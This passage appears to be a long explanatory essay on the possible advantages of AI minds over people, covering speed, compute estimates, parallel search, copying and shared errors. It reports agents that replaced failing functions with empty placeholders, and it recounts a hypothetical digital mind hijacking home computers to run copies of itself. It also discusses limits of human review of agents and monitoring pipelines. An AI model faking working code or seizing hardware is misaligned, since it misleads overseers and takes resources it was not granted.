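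Communication has much less room to improve, since signals in optical fibres already travel at about 70% of the speed of light. Light covers about 30 centimetres in a nanosecond, so a computer whose parts must all exchange signals within a nanosecond has to be smaller than that. If a mind were spread across several data centres, signals between its parts would take a long time by its own standards.

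The outside world would seem even slower. A camera that takes pictures a thousand times as often collects a thousandth of the light in each one, so the images become noisy. Motors and valves take time to respond, and a sensible decision has to wait for the information it depends on. Sandberg concludes that fast computation is most useful in small systems with strong signals, and least useful in large systems with weak and uncertain ones.

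When there is a deadline, though, a small gain in speed can matter enormously. A car's airbag controller has to decide within 15–30 milliseconds of a crash whether to inflate the airbag, and a perfect decision after a second would be useless. Sandberg cites claims that a one-millisecond advantage in financial markets is worth hundreds of millions of dollars or more, because the fastest trader takes most of the profit. Sotala argues that a small, steady advantage also adds up over time, since a mind that thinks 10% faster than an otherwise equal rival gains more than a month of thinking time every year.

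### The speed explosion

Faster AIs could speed up the research that makes computers faster. The AI researcher Ray Solomonoff set out this argument in 1985, and Chalmers calls it the "speed explosion". Suppose it takes two years of research to double the speed of computers, and AI researchers as capable as people take over the work. After two years they run twice as fast, so they finish the next two years' worth of research in one. The next doubling takes six months, and the one after that takes three. If the pattern continued, the times would add up to four years (2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + …), by which point the speed would be infinite.

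Chalmers notes that infinite speed is physically impossible, but he thinks a speed explosion could still take machines far beyond human speed fairly quickly. Sandberg's five orders of magnitude would allow about 17 doublings of speed. Faster thinking would not by itself make the researchers more intelligent, but Chalmers thinks a speed explosion would work especially well combined with improvements in intelligence.

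Weaker feedback delays the explosion but doesn't prevent it. If each two years' worth of research made the researchers only 26% faster, the gain from doubling memory bandwidth under Epoch's cube-root rule, the successive rounds of research would still take less than ten years in total.

A step that takes the same time in every round is a much bigger obstacle. Sotala gives the example of physically building the computers. If construction takes six months regardless of how fast the designers think, ten doublings take about nine years, and after that the doubling time stays just above six months. That would still be extraordinary progress. But if each doubling also needs twice as much research as the one before, the researchers' extra speed only offsets the extra work, and speed keeps doubling every two years.

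The original argument also relied on steady growth in processor speed. Sotala observed in 2012 that hardware was improving mainly by doing more calculations at once, which doesn't necessarily make a mind think faster. Yudkowsky, who gave a well-known version of the argument in 1996, later marked that essay as obsolete. The speed explosion could happen if every stage of making computers sped up together, but chip factories are an obvious stage that might not.

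### Can people keep up?

Even without a speed explosion, a machine can act faster than the people in charge of it. Sandberg calls the difference in speed between a system and its controllers a "cybernetic gap". Someone who steers a boat using old information tends to overcorrect, and the boat swings from side to side. If conditions change too fast for a controller to follow, control may fail suddenly. Sandberg adds that competition can make this worse, because a person who checks each decision becomes the slowest part of the system, and rivals may gain an advantage by removing such people from their own systems.

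The developers whom He and colleagues studied had a gap of this kind. The number of pull requests at their company grew 3.1-fold, but the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many. The share of pull requests reviewed by a person fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that got a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%. AI reviewers made up for much of this decline, as the share of pull requests they reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%. The share of changes that developers later had to undo didn't rise, which is evidence against a sudden drop in quality. But the researchers couldn't measure slower damage, such as code becoming harder to maintain.

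Sumner gave up on reading everything. He set at least two AI reviewers to look for faults in each piece of code, read samples himself, and changed the agents' instructions when he saw a pattern of mistakes. Within about two minutes of the start of the full translation, several agents had run commands that interfered with one another's work. Later, when some functions wouldn't compile, other agents replaced them with empty placeholders. In both cases he could stop the process, change the instructions and start again, because nothing had reached users yet.

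Supervision is harder when mistakes take effect immediately. Stock exchanges use automatic circuit breakers, which halt trading after certain price movements, so that nobody has to react within milliseconds. But people still have to work out in advance, at human speed, what should trigger such a safeguard. Sandberg warns that circuit breakers respond only to events their designers anticipated and can give a false sense of security about everything else.

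## What do more processors and a larger working memory add?

Amdahl's law limits how much time extra processors can save, because some steps have to happen one after another. But a computer with more processors can take on a larger job in the same time. Sotala cites John Gustafson's observation (1988) that the part of a job that processors can share usually grows with the amount of data, while the rest stays constant. Suppose a weather forecast would take one processor 100 hours, and 90 of those hours are work that processors can share. A thousand processors would finish in just over 10 hours. If the forecasters still allowed 100 hours, the thousand processors could do about 90,000 hours of shared work, which could go into a much more detailed forecast.

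Sotala suggests that more parallel processing power might let a mind pursue more trains of thought at once and consider more things before making a decision, though it would not make the mind think faster. He calls this "something like a greater working memory equivalent". How much power an artificial mind could spare for this depends on how much it needs just to match a person.

### How much computing does a brain do?

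The roboticist Hans Moravec (1998), in *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*, estimated the brain's computing power by scaling up from the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. The retina detects edges and movements at about a million points, ten times a second. Robot vision programs need about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina takes a billion instructions a second. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so matching the whole brain would take 10^14 instructions a second.

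The last step, scaling up from the retina to the whole brain, is the weakest. Moravec scaled by size, but he also puts the retina at 100 million neurons and the brain at 100 billion. Scaling by neurons would multiply the retina's figure by only 1,000 and make the estimate for the brain a hundred times smaller. The estimate also depends on the unit. Sotala gives Moravec's estimate as 10^11 FLOP per second, because he converts instructions to FLOP with a rough rule that raises the number to the power 0.8. He warns that no reliable conversion exists, and this one changes the estimate a thousandfold.

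In 2008, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom estimated the computing power needed to run an upload, which depends on how much of the brain's detail the upload has to reproduce. AI Impacts' *Brain performance in FLOPS* lists their figures for the three levels of detail that experts at a workshop considered most plausible. A model of neurons and the signals they send one another would need 10^18 FLOP per second. Tracking the electrical activity inside each neuron would raise this to 10^22, and tracking the cell's chemistry as well would raise it to 10^25.

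Nobody knows which level is enough. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) report that high-density electrical probes can now record several thousand neurons at once, up from a few hundred in earlier work. That is still a tiny sample of the neurons in a human brain.

In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), Joseph Carlsmith estimated how much computing power would be enough to do the brain's tasks, whether or not the computer worked like a brain. He consulted more than 30 experts and compared several methods. Modelling the brain's mechanisms in just enough detail to reproduce its abilities gave a range of 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP per second, which he found plausible. He gave less weight to estimates like Moravec's, partly because the retina differs from the rest of the brain.

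Another of Carlsmith's methods uses the brain's energy supply. According to Landauer's principle, erasing one bit of information takes at least about 3 × 10^−21 joules at body temperature. The brain's 20 watts could power at most about 7 × 10^21 erasures a second. Carlsmith doesn't consider this method conclusive, because it needs further assumptions about how the brain's computing relates to erasing bits, but he thinks the true requirement is unlikely to exceed such limits.

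Carlsmith thinks it more likely than not that 10^15 FLOP per second is enough, given the right software, and puts the chance that more than 10^21 is needed at less than 10%. He stresses that he is not a neuroscientist and that the field has no consensus.

AI Impacts collected published estimates of the brain's computing power that range from 10^12 to 10^28. Much of this spread comes from people answering different questions. Copying a brain molecule by molecule could take vastly more computing than doing the same work by another method, just as simulating every transistor in a pocket calculator takes far more than adding two numbers.

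The largest AI data centres now exceed many of these estimates. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* describes Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee, as the largest in the world. Epoch AI had projected that the site would match the computing capacity of 1.4 million H100 processors in 2026. At a peak of 10^15 FLOP per second each, that is 1.4 × 10^21 FLOP per second.

| Estimate | FLOP per second for one brain | Brains that 1.4 million H100s could match |
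|---|---|---|
| Moravec, counting one instruction as one FLOP | 10^14 | 14 million |
| Carlsmith's "more likely than not" figure | 10^15 | 1.4 million |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, signals between neurons | 10^18 | 1,400 |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, electrical activity inside neurons | 10^22 | 0.14 |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, cell chemistry | 10^25 | 0.00014 |

On the last estimate, the data centre would need about two hours to simulate one second of one person's brain activity.

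These comparisons cover only arithmetic. Moravec allowed one byte of memory for each of the brain's 100 trillion connections, or 100 terabytes. An H100 has 80 gigabytes, so it would take 1,250 of them to store one brain, even if a single H100 could do all the brain's calculations. Carlsmith also points out that the right software may be very hard to create. For both reasons, a data centre that can do as much arithmetic as a million brains is not equivalent to a million human-level workers.

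### Keeping the best of a thousand attempts

The simplest way to use many processors is to attempt the same task many times and keep the best result. Suppose each attempt draws a result at random from a continuous distribution, and u is the probability that another random draw would do at least as well. The attempt then scores −ln u nats, where one nat is about 1.44 bits. These scores follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 1.

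This makes the best of n attempts easy to calculate. Imagine n light bulbs that never age but fail at random, after one year on average. The first failure comes after an average of 1/n years. The other n − 1 bulbs are still as good as new, so the next failure takes another 1/(n − 1) years, and so on until the last bulb, which takes a full year by itself. The longest-lasting bulb corresponds to the best attempt, so

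average best score = 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n nats

The best of n independent random attempts has an expected optimisation power of about log₂ n + 0.83 bits when n is large. A thousand attempts give 10.8 bits and a million give 20.8, so a thousandfold increase in hardware, used to make a thousand times as many attempts, adds about 10 bits.

According to Epoch AI, the computing capacity of the largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024. If someone used all of that capacity for random search on one task, the score would rise by only about one bit every seven months, so gaining 10 bits would take nearly six years.

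Even this slow gain requires someone to recognise the best attempt. If nobody can and the choice is random, a thousand attempts are worth no more than one, which scores 1.44 bits on average. A reviewer who can tell whether an attempt is in the top tenth, but can't rank the attempts within that tenth, gets part of the benefit. Choosing at random among those attempts gives an average of 4.8 bits, and a million attempts are hardly better than a hundred.

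A reviewer's mistakes matter more when correct answers are rare. If one attempt in a million is correct, and the reviewer wrongly accepts one bad attempt in a thousand, the reviewer will accept roughly one correct answer and a thousand wrong ones per million attempts, and won't be able to tell which is correct.

Some AI systems write many chains of reasoning at once to answer a question, then choose the most common answer. This needs no outside judge, but it works only if the wrong answers vary. If each chain has a 40% chance of reaching the right answer and the wrong ones rarely agree, the right answer will almost always win the vote, given enough chains. But if 45% of the chains make the same mistake, adding more chains only makes that wrong answer more certain to win. Instances of one model have learned from the same data, so shared mistakes are a real danger.

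### Why guided search does better

Random search doesn't use what earlier attempts have revealed. A lock with 20 on-off switches has about a million settings, only one of which opens it. If a wrong setting gives no clue, finding the right one takes about half a million tries on average. But if a display shows how many switches are correct, someone can open the lock within about 20 tries by flipping each switch in turn and keeping the changes that raise the number.

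Parallel attempts are much more powerful when someone can check each stage of a task separately. If a task has ten independent stages, making a thousand attempts at each and keeping the best yields 108 bits, because scores add across independent stages. The same 10,000 attempts at the whole task would yield only about 14 bits. A programmer who runs tests after each change benefits from this, but someone who can judge a plan only by its outcome years later does not.

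The technology writer Ramez Naam argues that more computing will bring machines only modest gains, because many interesting problems become far harder as they get bigger. If each item added to a problem doubles the work, a machine with a thousand times more computing can handle only ten more items. *Complexity no Bar to AI* replies that proofs of such difficulty usually concern worst cases and exact answers. A standard example of a hard problem is finding the shortest route through many cities. The largest case that the essay lists as solved exactly has 85,900 cities, but by 2007 programs had found a route through 1,904,711 cities that was within 0.0474% of the shortest possible.

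Approximation works well for delivery routes and most plans, where a nearly perfect answer is almost as useful as a perfect one. It helps much less with a mathematical proof, where one false step can make the whole argument worthless. The essay also points out that people face the same mathematical limits, so a machine only needs better shortcuts than ours to outperform us.

### A search for proofs nobody had found

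A computer can check a proof even when finding it is extremely hard, so mathematics is a good place to test what extra attempts achieve. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) tested AI systems on open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who keeps a catalogue of these problems, chose 68 of the 652 that were unsolved in August 2026, looking for the most interesting and apparently difficult. A model had to prove or disprove each statement in Lean, a programming language for proofs, and a program then checked the result.

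Five models each got one attempt per problem, with limits of $300 and 72 hours of working time. GPT-6 Astra solved two problems, for $218 and $247, and the other four models solved none. At that success rate, a solution costs about $10,000 on average, which the researchers consider modest for an important open problem.

Astra's failures were not all due to the tight limit. OpenAI had not yet published the model's prices, so the researchers calculated its spending at an older model's prices, which turned out to be about half as high. Its unsuccessful attempts actually cost $545–572 each. One attempt succeeded for $405, and the researchers left it out of the official score.

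Adamczewski and Bloom also made further attempts with larger budgets and different set-ups. Across all attempts, Astra solved five of the 68 problems at a total cost of over $220,000, compared with roughly $20,000 for the official test. About eleven times the money bought two and a half times as many solutions. They conclude that "spending more finds more", which is true, but they did not vary the budget systematically, so we can't tell from their figures how quickly the returns fall.

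One of the five was a question Erdős had worked on since 1931. It concerns sets of n positive whole numbers in which no two different groups have the same total, such as 1, 2, 4 and 8. Erdős asked whether the largest number must be at least some fixed fraction of 2^n. Astra proved that no fixed fraction works.

The repeated attempts show that real search is very different from drawing lots. Astra solved one problem in all six attempts and another in all four. Of the other three problems it solved, it succeeded in two of four attempts on one and in one of three on each of the others. On 56 of the remaining problems, it made 172 attempts in total and all of them failed. If its average chance of success on those had been even 2% per attempt, and the attempts had been independent, the probability of failing every time would have been only about 3%. More attempts helped with a few problems of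 intermediate difficulty and made no visible difference to most.

The attempts used more than one idea, though. After a first look, the researchers thought the six solutions to one problem contained three distinct arguments.

Requiring a formal proof also makes the test harder than ordinary mathematics. The format makes the best attempt easy to recognise, but it can make every attempt take more work. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) gives the example of an earlier AI result whose written proof took 18 pages. The Lean version ran to 1.2 million lines, mainly because it had to derive a deep result that the written proof could cite. Astra may therefore have failed on some problems because it could not translate a good argument into Lean.

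By 29 October 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) counted 17 of the 68 problems as solved by someone, many of them in a release of over 700 proofs by OpenAI that month. According to Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026), OpenAI said that its unreleased model had produced 372 results on open problems, almost all from a single agent and a single prompt. That suggests the gains came from a better model rather than from more agents. But a company can run a single agent many times and publish only the successes, so we would need to know the number of attempts and their cost to distinguish the effect of a better model from that of more runs.

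### Four items and a million tokens

The psychologist Nelson Cowan estimated that human working memory, which holds information while we use it, can hold about four items. An item can be a familiar group, so someone may remember the letters FBICIANSA as three agencies instead of nine letters. Chess experts can hold more of a position in mind than beginners partly because they see it in larger groups.

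Some language models have a context window of a million tokens. Dividing that by the four items a person can hold in working memory doesn't give the model's advantage, because the two numbers measure different things. A context window is more like a book open on a desk, except that the model can consult every page at once. At 5.3 tokens a second, a person would need 52 hours to read a million tokens, and would forget most of the exact wording while reading.

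The model consults its context through a mechanism called attention. In each layer, it computes three lists of numbers for every token, known as a query, a key and a value. It compares the current token's query with the key of every token so far, by multiplying the two lists number by number and adding up the products. The result, after some scaling, is a score s for how well the two match. The model then turns the scores into shares that add up to 1:

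share of token i = e^(s_i) / (e^(s_1) + e^(s_2) + … + e^(s_n))

Finally, it adds up the values, weighted by these shares, and passes the result on. A model does this many times in parallel in each layer to find different kinds of match. The keys and values are the stored record that takes up memory for every user of a shared machine.

Attention makes some tasks very easy, such as finding a name on page 900 that the model had not singled out beforehand. But the formula also shows how a longer input can reduce the share of attention a relevant token gets. Suppose one relevant token scores 10 points higher than every other token. It gets 96% of the attention among 1,000 others, 18% among 100,000, and only 2% among a million. Training can produce larger differences in score, and real models combine many such comparisons, so their accuracy need not fall this steeply. Even so, models can miss a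 fact well inside the window, especially when other passages resemble it or the question uses different words.

Working memory also involves updating its contents. Someone keeping a running total in their head replaces the old number with the new one. In a standard language model, the keys and values of earlier tokens don't change, so the old total stays in the context with the new one, and attention has to give more weight to the current one. A model can write down each new total, much as a person would on paper.

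Long chains of reasoning pose a related problem. If one note leads to a second, which leads to a third, the model has to find each note before it can look for the next. Its fixed number of layers limits how many of these steps it can follow before it writes a token. To follow more steps, it has to write out intermediate results and read them back. A larger context window gives it more room for these results but does not increase how much it can work out in a single pass.

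GPT-6 Astra scored far higher on ARC-AGI-3 with a harness that included OpenAI's context-management features than with the standard harness, which suggests that what a system keeps in its context can matter a great deal. The harnesses may differ in other ways, so memory may not explain the whole gap. A system would have little need for such features if its context had room for everything and it could always pick out what mattered.

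A longer context window also requires more computation. If the model compares every token with all the earlier ones, ten times as much text requires about a hundred times as many comparisons. Extra processors can share this work, which is perhaps the closest current systems come to turning parallel processing power into working memory. But developers also have to train the model to use long texts well, which takes more than extra hardware.

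### Is a bigger brain a good comparison?

Sotala was right that parallel hardware lets an artificial mind pursue more trains of thought, but his comparison with working memory is weaker. If a thousand instances each read a different report, they would still have to share their findings, and some instance would have to combine them, before any one mind had considered all thousand reports.

He supports the comparison with studies in which brain size correlates with intelligence among rats, among humans and across species, and infers that more parallel power could make a mind more intelligent in general. Among people, the correlation is modest. A correlation of 0.3, for example, would account for only 9% of the variance in test scores, and some of that might come from causes that affect both brain size and scores, such as childhood nutrition. Across species, brain size can't fully explain intelligence,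 since elephants and some whales have much larger brains than humans do.

Growing up with a larger brain also differs from getting more processors later. An animal learns with all its neurons from the start, so extra ones can change what it knows and how it thinks, whereas extra processors leave a trained model's weights unchanged. A model with more weights is a closer equivalent of a larger brain, but developers have to train it from the beginning or at least train it further. Sotala's evidence from brain size is therefore a better argument for building larger models than for running an existing model on more machines.

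## What follows from being able to copy a trained system?

Raising a second skilled worker takes as long as raising the first, because each child has to learn everything from the beginning. According to Sotala, producing a worker takes nine months of pregnancy and then two or even three decades, depending on the job. He cites a 2010 estimate that raising an American child costs between $216,000 and $252,000 over 18 years.

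A trained model is a file. If it has a trillion weights of one byte each, a connection that carries 10 billion bits a second can copy it in about 13 minutes. The copy needs hardware to run on, but it has all the original's skills as soon as it starts running.

Sotala considered whether a digital mind might steal the hardware to run its copies. He assumed it could hijack 350,000 home computers, as many as the largest networks of infected machines he knew of, and that each was a hundred times as powerful as a computer of 2012. If the mind needed 10^13 FLOP per second, it could run 12,000 copies of itself. But each copy would be spread over about 29 machines, and a large language model would be very slow if its parts had to exchange results over home internet connections for every token. Data centres are a much better place to run copies, but their owners are more likely to notice the theft.

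### Paying once to train and every time to run

If training a model costs F and running one copy for a year costs c, then n copies cost F + nc for the year, or F/n + c each. As n grows, each copy's share of the training cost shrinks towards zero, while its running cost stays the same.

Training xAI's model Grok 4 took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, according to Epoch AI, and was the largest known training run when Epoch compiled the figure. A model that uses 100 billion weights for each token needs about 2 × 10^11 FLOP per token. The computation used to train Grok 4 would be enough for such a model to write 2.5 quadrillion tokens. One copy writing 50 tokens a second would take 1.6 million years to do that, so nobody would train a model on that scale to run a single copy.

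Anthropic's accounts show both kinds of cost. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026), the company spent $8.95 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, and only $2.38 billion of that went on serving paying customers. The outlet estimates that at least $5.93 billion went on training, research and internal use. That figure isn't purely a training cost, because internal use includes running copies for Anthropic's own staff. Still, it suggests that "paid for once" is a little optimistic, since a developer also pays for failed experiments and for a new model when rivals overtake the old one.

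### How many copies could the training hardware run?

Once training ends, the developer can use the same chips to run the result. The number of instances they can support is

training FLOP ÷ (training time × FLOP per token × tokens per second)

If the training run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP lasted 100 days (8.64 million seconds), the hardware performed about 5.8 × 10^19 FLOP per second. An instance that writes 50 tokens per second, at 2 × 10^11 FLOP per token, needs 10^13 FLOP per second. The same hardware could therefore run about 5.8 million instances at once.

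This assumes that the chips do as much useful arithmetic when running a model as when training it. They usually do less, because they spend so much time waiting for data from memory. At a tenth of the training efficiency, there would be 580,000 instances. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* assumes that chips running a model reach 5–30% of their peak. If the chips reached 40% in training, that range would give about 720,000 to 4.3 million instances.

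The model's size is another uncertain assumption. Epoch AI guesses that GPT-5 uses 50 to 300 billion weights per token, so 100 billion is reasonable for a current model. But training takes about six operations per weight for each token, so a run of this size would train a model using 100 billion weights per token on some 830 trillion tokens. Developers who publish such figures usually report tens of trillions. Practice on problems could add a great deal to that, but the run may well have produced a larger model. If that model used ten times as many weights per token, only a tenth as many instances could run.

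Memory could also limit the number of copies before computing speed does. At 40% of peak speed, the training run would have needed about 145,000 H100s, which together hold 11.6 petabytes. If each instance uses half a gigabyte to store its conversation, 5.8 million instances need 2.9 petabytes. Agents that work through long documents might need ten times as much, which wouldn't fit.

Published estimates are of similar size, although they count different things. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI could deploy about 7 million "digital workers" with GPT-5, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to around 300 million. It divided roughly 19 trillion tokens a day by the number of tokens that correspond to a person's working day, combining two estimates of that number. The first assumes that a person thinks at 380 words a minute for eight hours, or 240,000 tokens a day, which gives about 80 million workers.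 The second uses the tokens that GPT-5 needs for software tasks that take people a known time, or 800,000 to 8 million a day, which gives 2.4 to 24 million workers. Dividing OpenAI's computing power by that of a human brain, at 10^15 FLOP per second, would have given only about 100,000.

An instance that writes 50 tokens a second around the clock produces 4.3 million tokens a day. On tasks it can do, the instance does the work of between half a person and five people, by the software-task method.

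*Counting AGIs* quotes an estimate that OpenAI could have run around 300,000 copies of GPT-4 in parallel, each writing 10 words a second. It also quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who expects that the hardware used to train a future powerful model will be able to run millions of instances. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* expects that by the end of 2027 a leading company could use 6% of its computing power to run about a million superintelligent copies at 500 words a second each. Their total output would be a little over twice that of the 5.8 million instances in the example. This forecast depends on large efficiency gains that nobody has yet made. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* summarises an October 2026 report that bases its estimate on memory instead of arithmetic, and calculates that the memory shipped through 2027 could support 33 to 171 million leading-model agents.

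| Source | Number | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Worked example | 580,000 to 5.8 million | Instances on the hardware of one training run |
| Quoted in *Counting AGIs* | 300,000 | Copies of GPT-4 at 10 words a second |
| Epoch AI | 7 million | Human-equivalent workers at OpenAI, using GPT-5 |
| AI 2027 | 1 million | Very fast copies on 6% of one company's computing power in 2027 |
| Epoch AI | 33–171 million | Agents on memory shipped through 2027 |
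| Anthropic | 30,000 | Agents running on its main internal platform in August 2026 |

The last row is the only count of agents at work. Anthropic published it in September 2026, as Soni reports in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*. It covers research and engineering on one platform and leaves out the instances that serve customers, so Anthropic could run far more. On the example's assumptions, 30,000 instances would need only about 3,000 H100s, even with each chip at a tenth of its peak. Anthropic's models may be larger than the one in the example, but a shortage of chips probably isn't the only reason the count is so far below the estimates. Someone also has to find useful work for the agents and deal with the results.

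Anthropic screens every action before an agent carries it out, and the agents made more than a billion decisions in August. If the 30,000 agents made all of them, each made one about every 80 seconds. No staff could check that many, so other software does most of the checking. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* adds that a second system flags about 100,000 records of agents' work a week, of which about 50 reach a person.

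### Passing on a skill

Copying a mind copies everything it knows, but a single skill can also be transferred, which Sotala treats as copying part of a mind. He mentions an extreme case from Bostrom in which a whole population relies on very few shared modules and learns little for itself. Instances of a language model already share nearly all their skills in this way, because they share weights. If a developer trains the model further on tax law and replaces the file, every instance started afterwards is better at tax law. But the same weights also support the model's other skills, so the extra training can make it worse at something nobody thought to check.

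A cheaper method leaves the original weights alone and adds a small set of new ones. Most of a model's weights form large tables of numbers, called matrices. In low-rank adaptation, which researchers at Microsoft introduced in 2021, the developer keeps a matrix W fixed and trains two thin matrices, B and A, whose product adjusts it:

W′ = W + BA

A weight matrix W with 10,000 rows and 10,000 columns holds 100 million weights. An add-on that changes W by the product of two thin matrices, B with 16 columns and A with 16 rows, holds only 320,000, or about 0.3% as many. A company can keep hundreds of these add-ons and load whichever one a customer needs. Because B and A are so thin, their product can change W in only 16 independent directions. That is often enough to specialise a model in tasks it can already partly do, but less likely to be enough to add a large body of new knowledge.

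A skill file contains instructions in ordinary language, such as how one company files its expenses, and sometimes small programs. An agent reads the file into its context when a task calls for it, without any change to the model's weights. Any instance can use the file within seconds, and people can read and correct it. However, the file takes up room in the context and helps only a model that can already follow it.

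Of these three, only the written file moves easily between different models. An add-on for one model usually doesn't fit the matrices of another. Even if the sizes match, the numbers mean different things. If two of a model's artificial neurons were swapped along with all their connections, the model would behave exactly as before, but an add-on trained on the original would adjust the wrong neurons. Separately trained models differ in this way throughout. The same problem affects the keys and values that a model stores as it reads. Another instance of that model can use a copy of them, but a different model has to read the text again.

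When nobody can write a skill down, a developer can train a second model on the first one's answers. This is much like the teaching that Hinton described as the only way for mortal devices to share knowledge, except that a digital model can be trained on millions of examples.

Copies of a trained system don't automatically share new skills. A standard language model's weights stay fixed while it works, so what one instance discovers on a job is lost to the others unless it saves notes or a developer uses the record for training. Epoch AI argues that millions of digital workers could accumulate knowledge much more quickly than people if they learned from their work and shared the results. Today's systems are much better at sharing results than at learning from their work.

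### Hanson's copyable workers

Robin Hanson, the economist who objected to Yudkowsky's ratio, has written about copyable workers since 1994. As Sotala summarises the argument, such workers could quickly dominate large parts of the economy, because the mind that accepted the lowest wage could be copied until demand for that type of worker was met.

If a copy costs $2 an hour to run and its work sells for $50 an hour, the owner makes $48 an hour on each copy and has a reason to create more. Each additional copy has to take on slightly less valuable work, so the price falls. Copying stops being profitable when the price reaches $2. At that point, a person who does the same work can't charge more than $2 an hour either.

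Sotala adds that these workers would each be poor but would together control a lot of wealth. That depends on how quickly wages fall as the number of workers grows. If the wage falls with the square root of their number, a drop from $50 to $2 takes 625 times as many workers, and their combined pay is 25 times what it was. If the wage halves whenever the number of workers doubles, the same drop takes 25 times as many workers, and their combined pay doesn't change. In the first case, Hanson pictures "insectlike urban densities", with billions of digital minds in the volume of a skyscraper, paying rents that most people could not afford.

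However, the cost of hardware isn't fixed. If a chip can earn $50 an hour by running a worker, its owner has no reason to rent it out for $2. Wages then fall only as fast as factories can add chips, and until then the chips' owners collect most of the gain. This seems close to the present situation, since, according to Anthropic's filing, its customers want more computing than it can supply.

The developer also has to recover the cost of training. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic's revenue was $16.29 billion, nearly seven times what it spent on serving customers, so its prices were far above the cost of running copies. It still made an operating loss of $693 million, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books* (2026). If competition drove prices down to running costs, no developer could pay for the next model out of sales. Hanson's argument applies better to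 a model that already exists, especially one whose weights anybody can download, because then no single owner can keep the price up.

Epoch AI finds that the cost of reaching a fixed level of performance on five benchmarks has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023. More efficient models and cheaper chips probably account for much of that, so it isn't clear how much is due to competition, though the cause makes little difference to workers.

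The example also assumes that a copy can do the whole job. Epoch AI estimates that a programming task that takes an engineer an hour costs $50 to $100, and that GPT-5 can complete it for $1 to $10. If engineers still have to do the rest of the job, cheaper programming could increase demand for that work and raise their pay. Hanson's conclusion follows only for workers whom copies can replace completely. The minds' reluctance to work would be a weaker obstacle, because the argument requires only one capable mind that accepts the low wage. A legal limit on copying would be more of an obstacle if governments could enforce it.

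### When every copy has the same blind spot

A group of people can be more reliable than its members because they make different mistakes. If 15 people each answer 80% of yes-or-no questions correctly, and their errors are independent, the majority is right 99.6% of the time. Fifteen copies of a system with the same accuracy would be right only 80% of the time if they always gave the same answer. Copies of a language model vary a little, since they usually choose their words partly at random, but they share what they learned in training.

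Even separately trained models share many errors. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on multiple-choice questions. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of all 15 was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, partly because weak models' votes counted as much as strong models' votes. On 98.4% of questions, at least one model was right, which the paper takes to mean that the group "knows" the answer. That is generous, because if each question had four options, at least one of 15 random guessers would be right 98.7% of the time.

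*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) looked at a much wider range of models, including 349 in one collection of test results and 71 in another. Models from the same family agreed especially often when both were wrong. But two models from different companies, with no publicly stated connection, gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both missed. More accurate models also had more strongly correlated errors. Faults in the answer key could explain part of this, since two good models would both be marked wrong for giving the same correct answer. If the rest of the correlation is real, it becomes harder to use one model to catch another's mistakes as models improve.

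Forecasts show how quickly the benefit of a crowd disappears. If n forecasts are equally accurate on average and the errors of any two have correlation r, their average is as good as that of

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent forecasts. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared predictions by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77. At that level, three models are worth 1.2 independent forecasters, and no number of models could be worth more than 1.3. The paper gives 0.1 to 0.3 as typical for people. With a correlation of 0.2, three people are worth 2.1 independent forecasters, and a large crowd is worth almost five.

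The comparison with people is rough because the human figures come from earlier research. Surprising events also push every forecaster's error in the same direction, even when the forecasters think differently. Removing questions whose answers might have been in the models' training data left the correlation almost unchanged, at 0.78.

These three papers compared different models. Copies of one model have more in common than different models do, so their errors are presumably at least as correlated. It helps to check the copies' work with something that doesn't share their training, such as a program that runs tests or a person who knows the subject.

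Copies of a system may also share its faults. Thirty thousand copies may all mishandle the same 1% of cases, whereas thirty thousand employees with that error rate will mostly mishandle different ones, and a colleague may notice. A deceptive web page that fools one copy may fool the rest. But once somebody finds the fault and trains it away, the developer can replace every copy with the corrected version, which is much quicker than retraining thirty thousand people.

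## Do AI systems communicate and cooperate better than people?

Copies of a skilled mind are more useful if they can share what they find and work towards the same goal. Sotala expected digital minds to do both better than people. He attributed many human misunderstandings to people using the same word for slightly different concepts. Copies of one mind would have the same concepts, and they could also send each other far more information at a time.

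### Tokens and internal states

The linguist Christophe Coupé and colleagues compared 17 languages in *Different Languages, Similar Encoding Efficiency* (2019) and found that speech carries about 39 bits a second. Speakers of languages with simple syllables, such as Japanese, say more syllables per second, so the rate is roughly the same across languages. The estimate is probably too high, because it accounts only for how well one syllable predicts the next, and a listener who follows the whole conversation can predict much more. If each letter carries one bit, ordinary speech carries closer to 15 bits a second.

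A token from a vocabulary of 200,000 can carry at most log₂ 200,000, or 17.6 bits. A model that writes 78 tokens a second could therefore send up to 1,370 bits a second, but only if every token were equally likely, which would make the text gibberish. Sensible text at that speed carries about 300 bits a second, as estimated earlier, which is still about 20 times as much as speech. The receiving model can also process all the tokens of a message at once, whereas a person has to read them in order.

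Models could in principle send each other their internal states instead of words. Before choosing a token, a model computes a long list of numbers called a hidden state. A list of 10,000 16-bit numbers could carry 160,000 bits, about 9,000 times as much as one token. *Beyond tokens* (Liu, 2026), a survey of attempts to send hidden states between models, gives a similar ratio. A hidden state also reflects the alternatives to the chosen token and the probability the model assigned to each, and most of this information is lost when the model outputs a single token.

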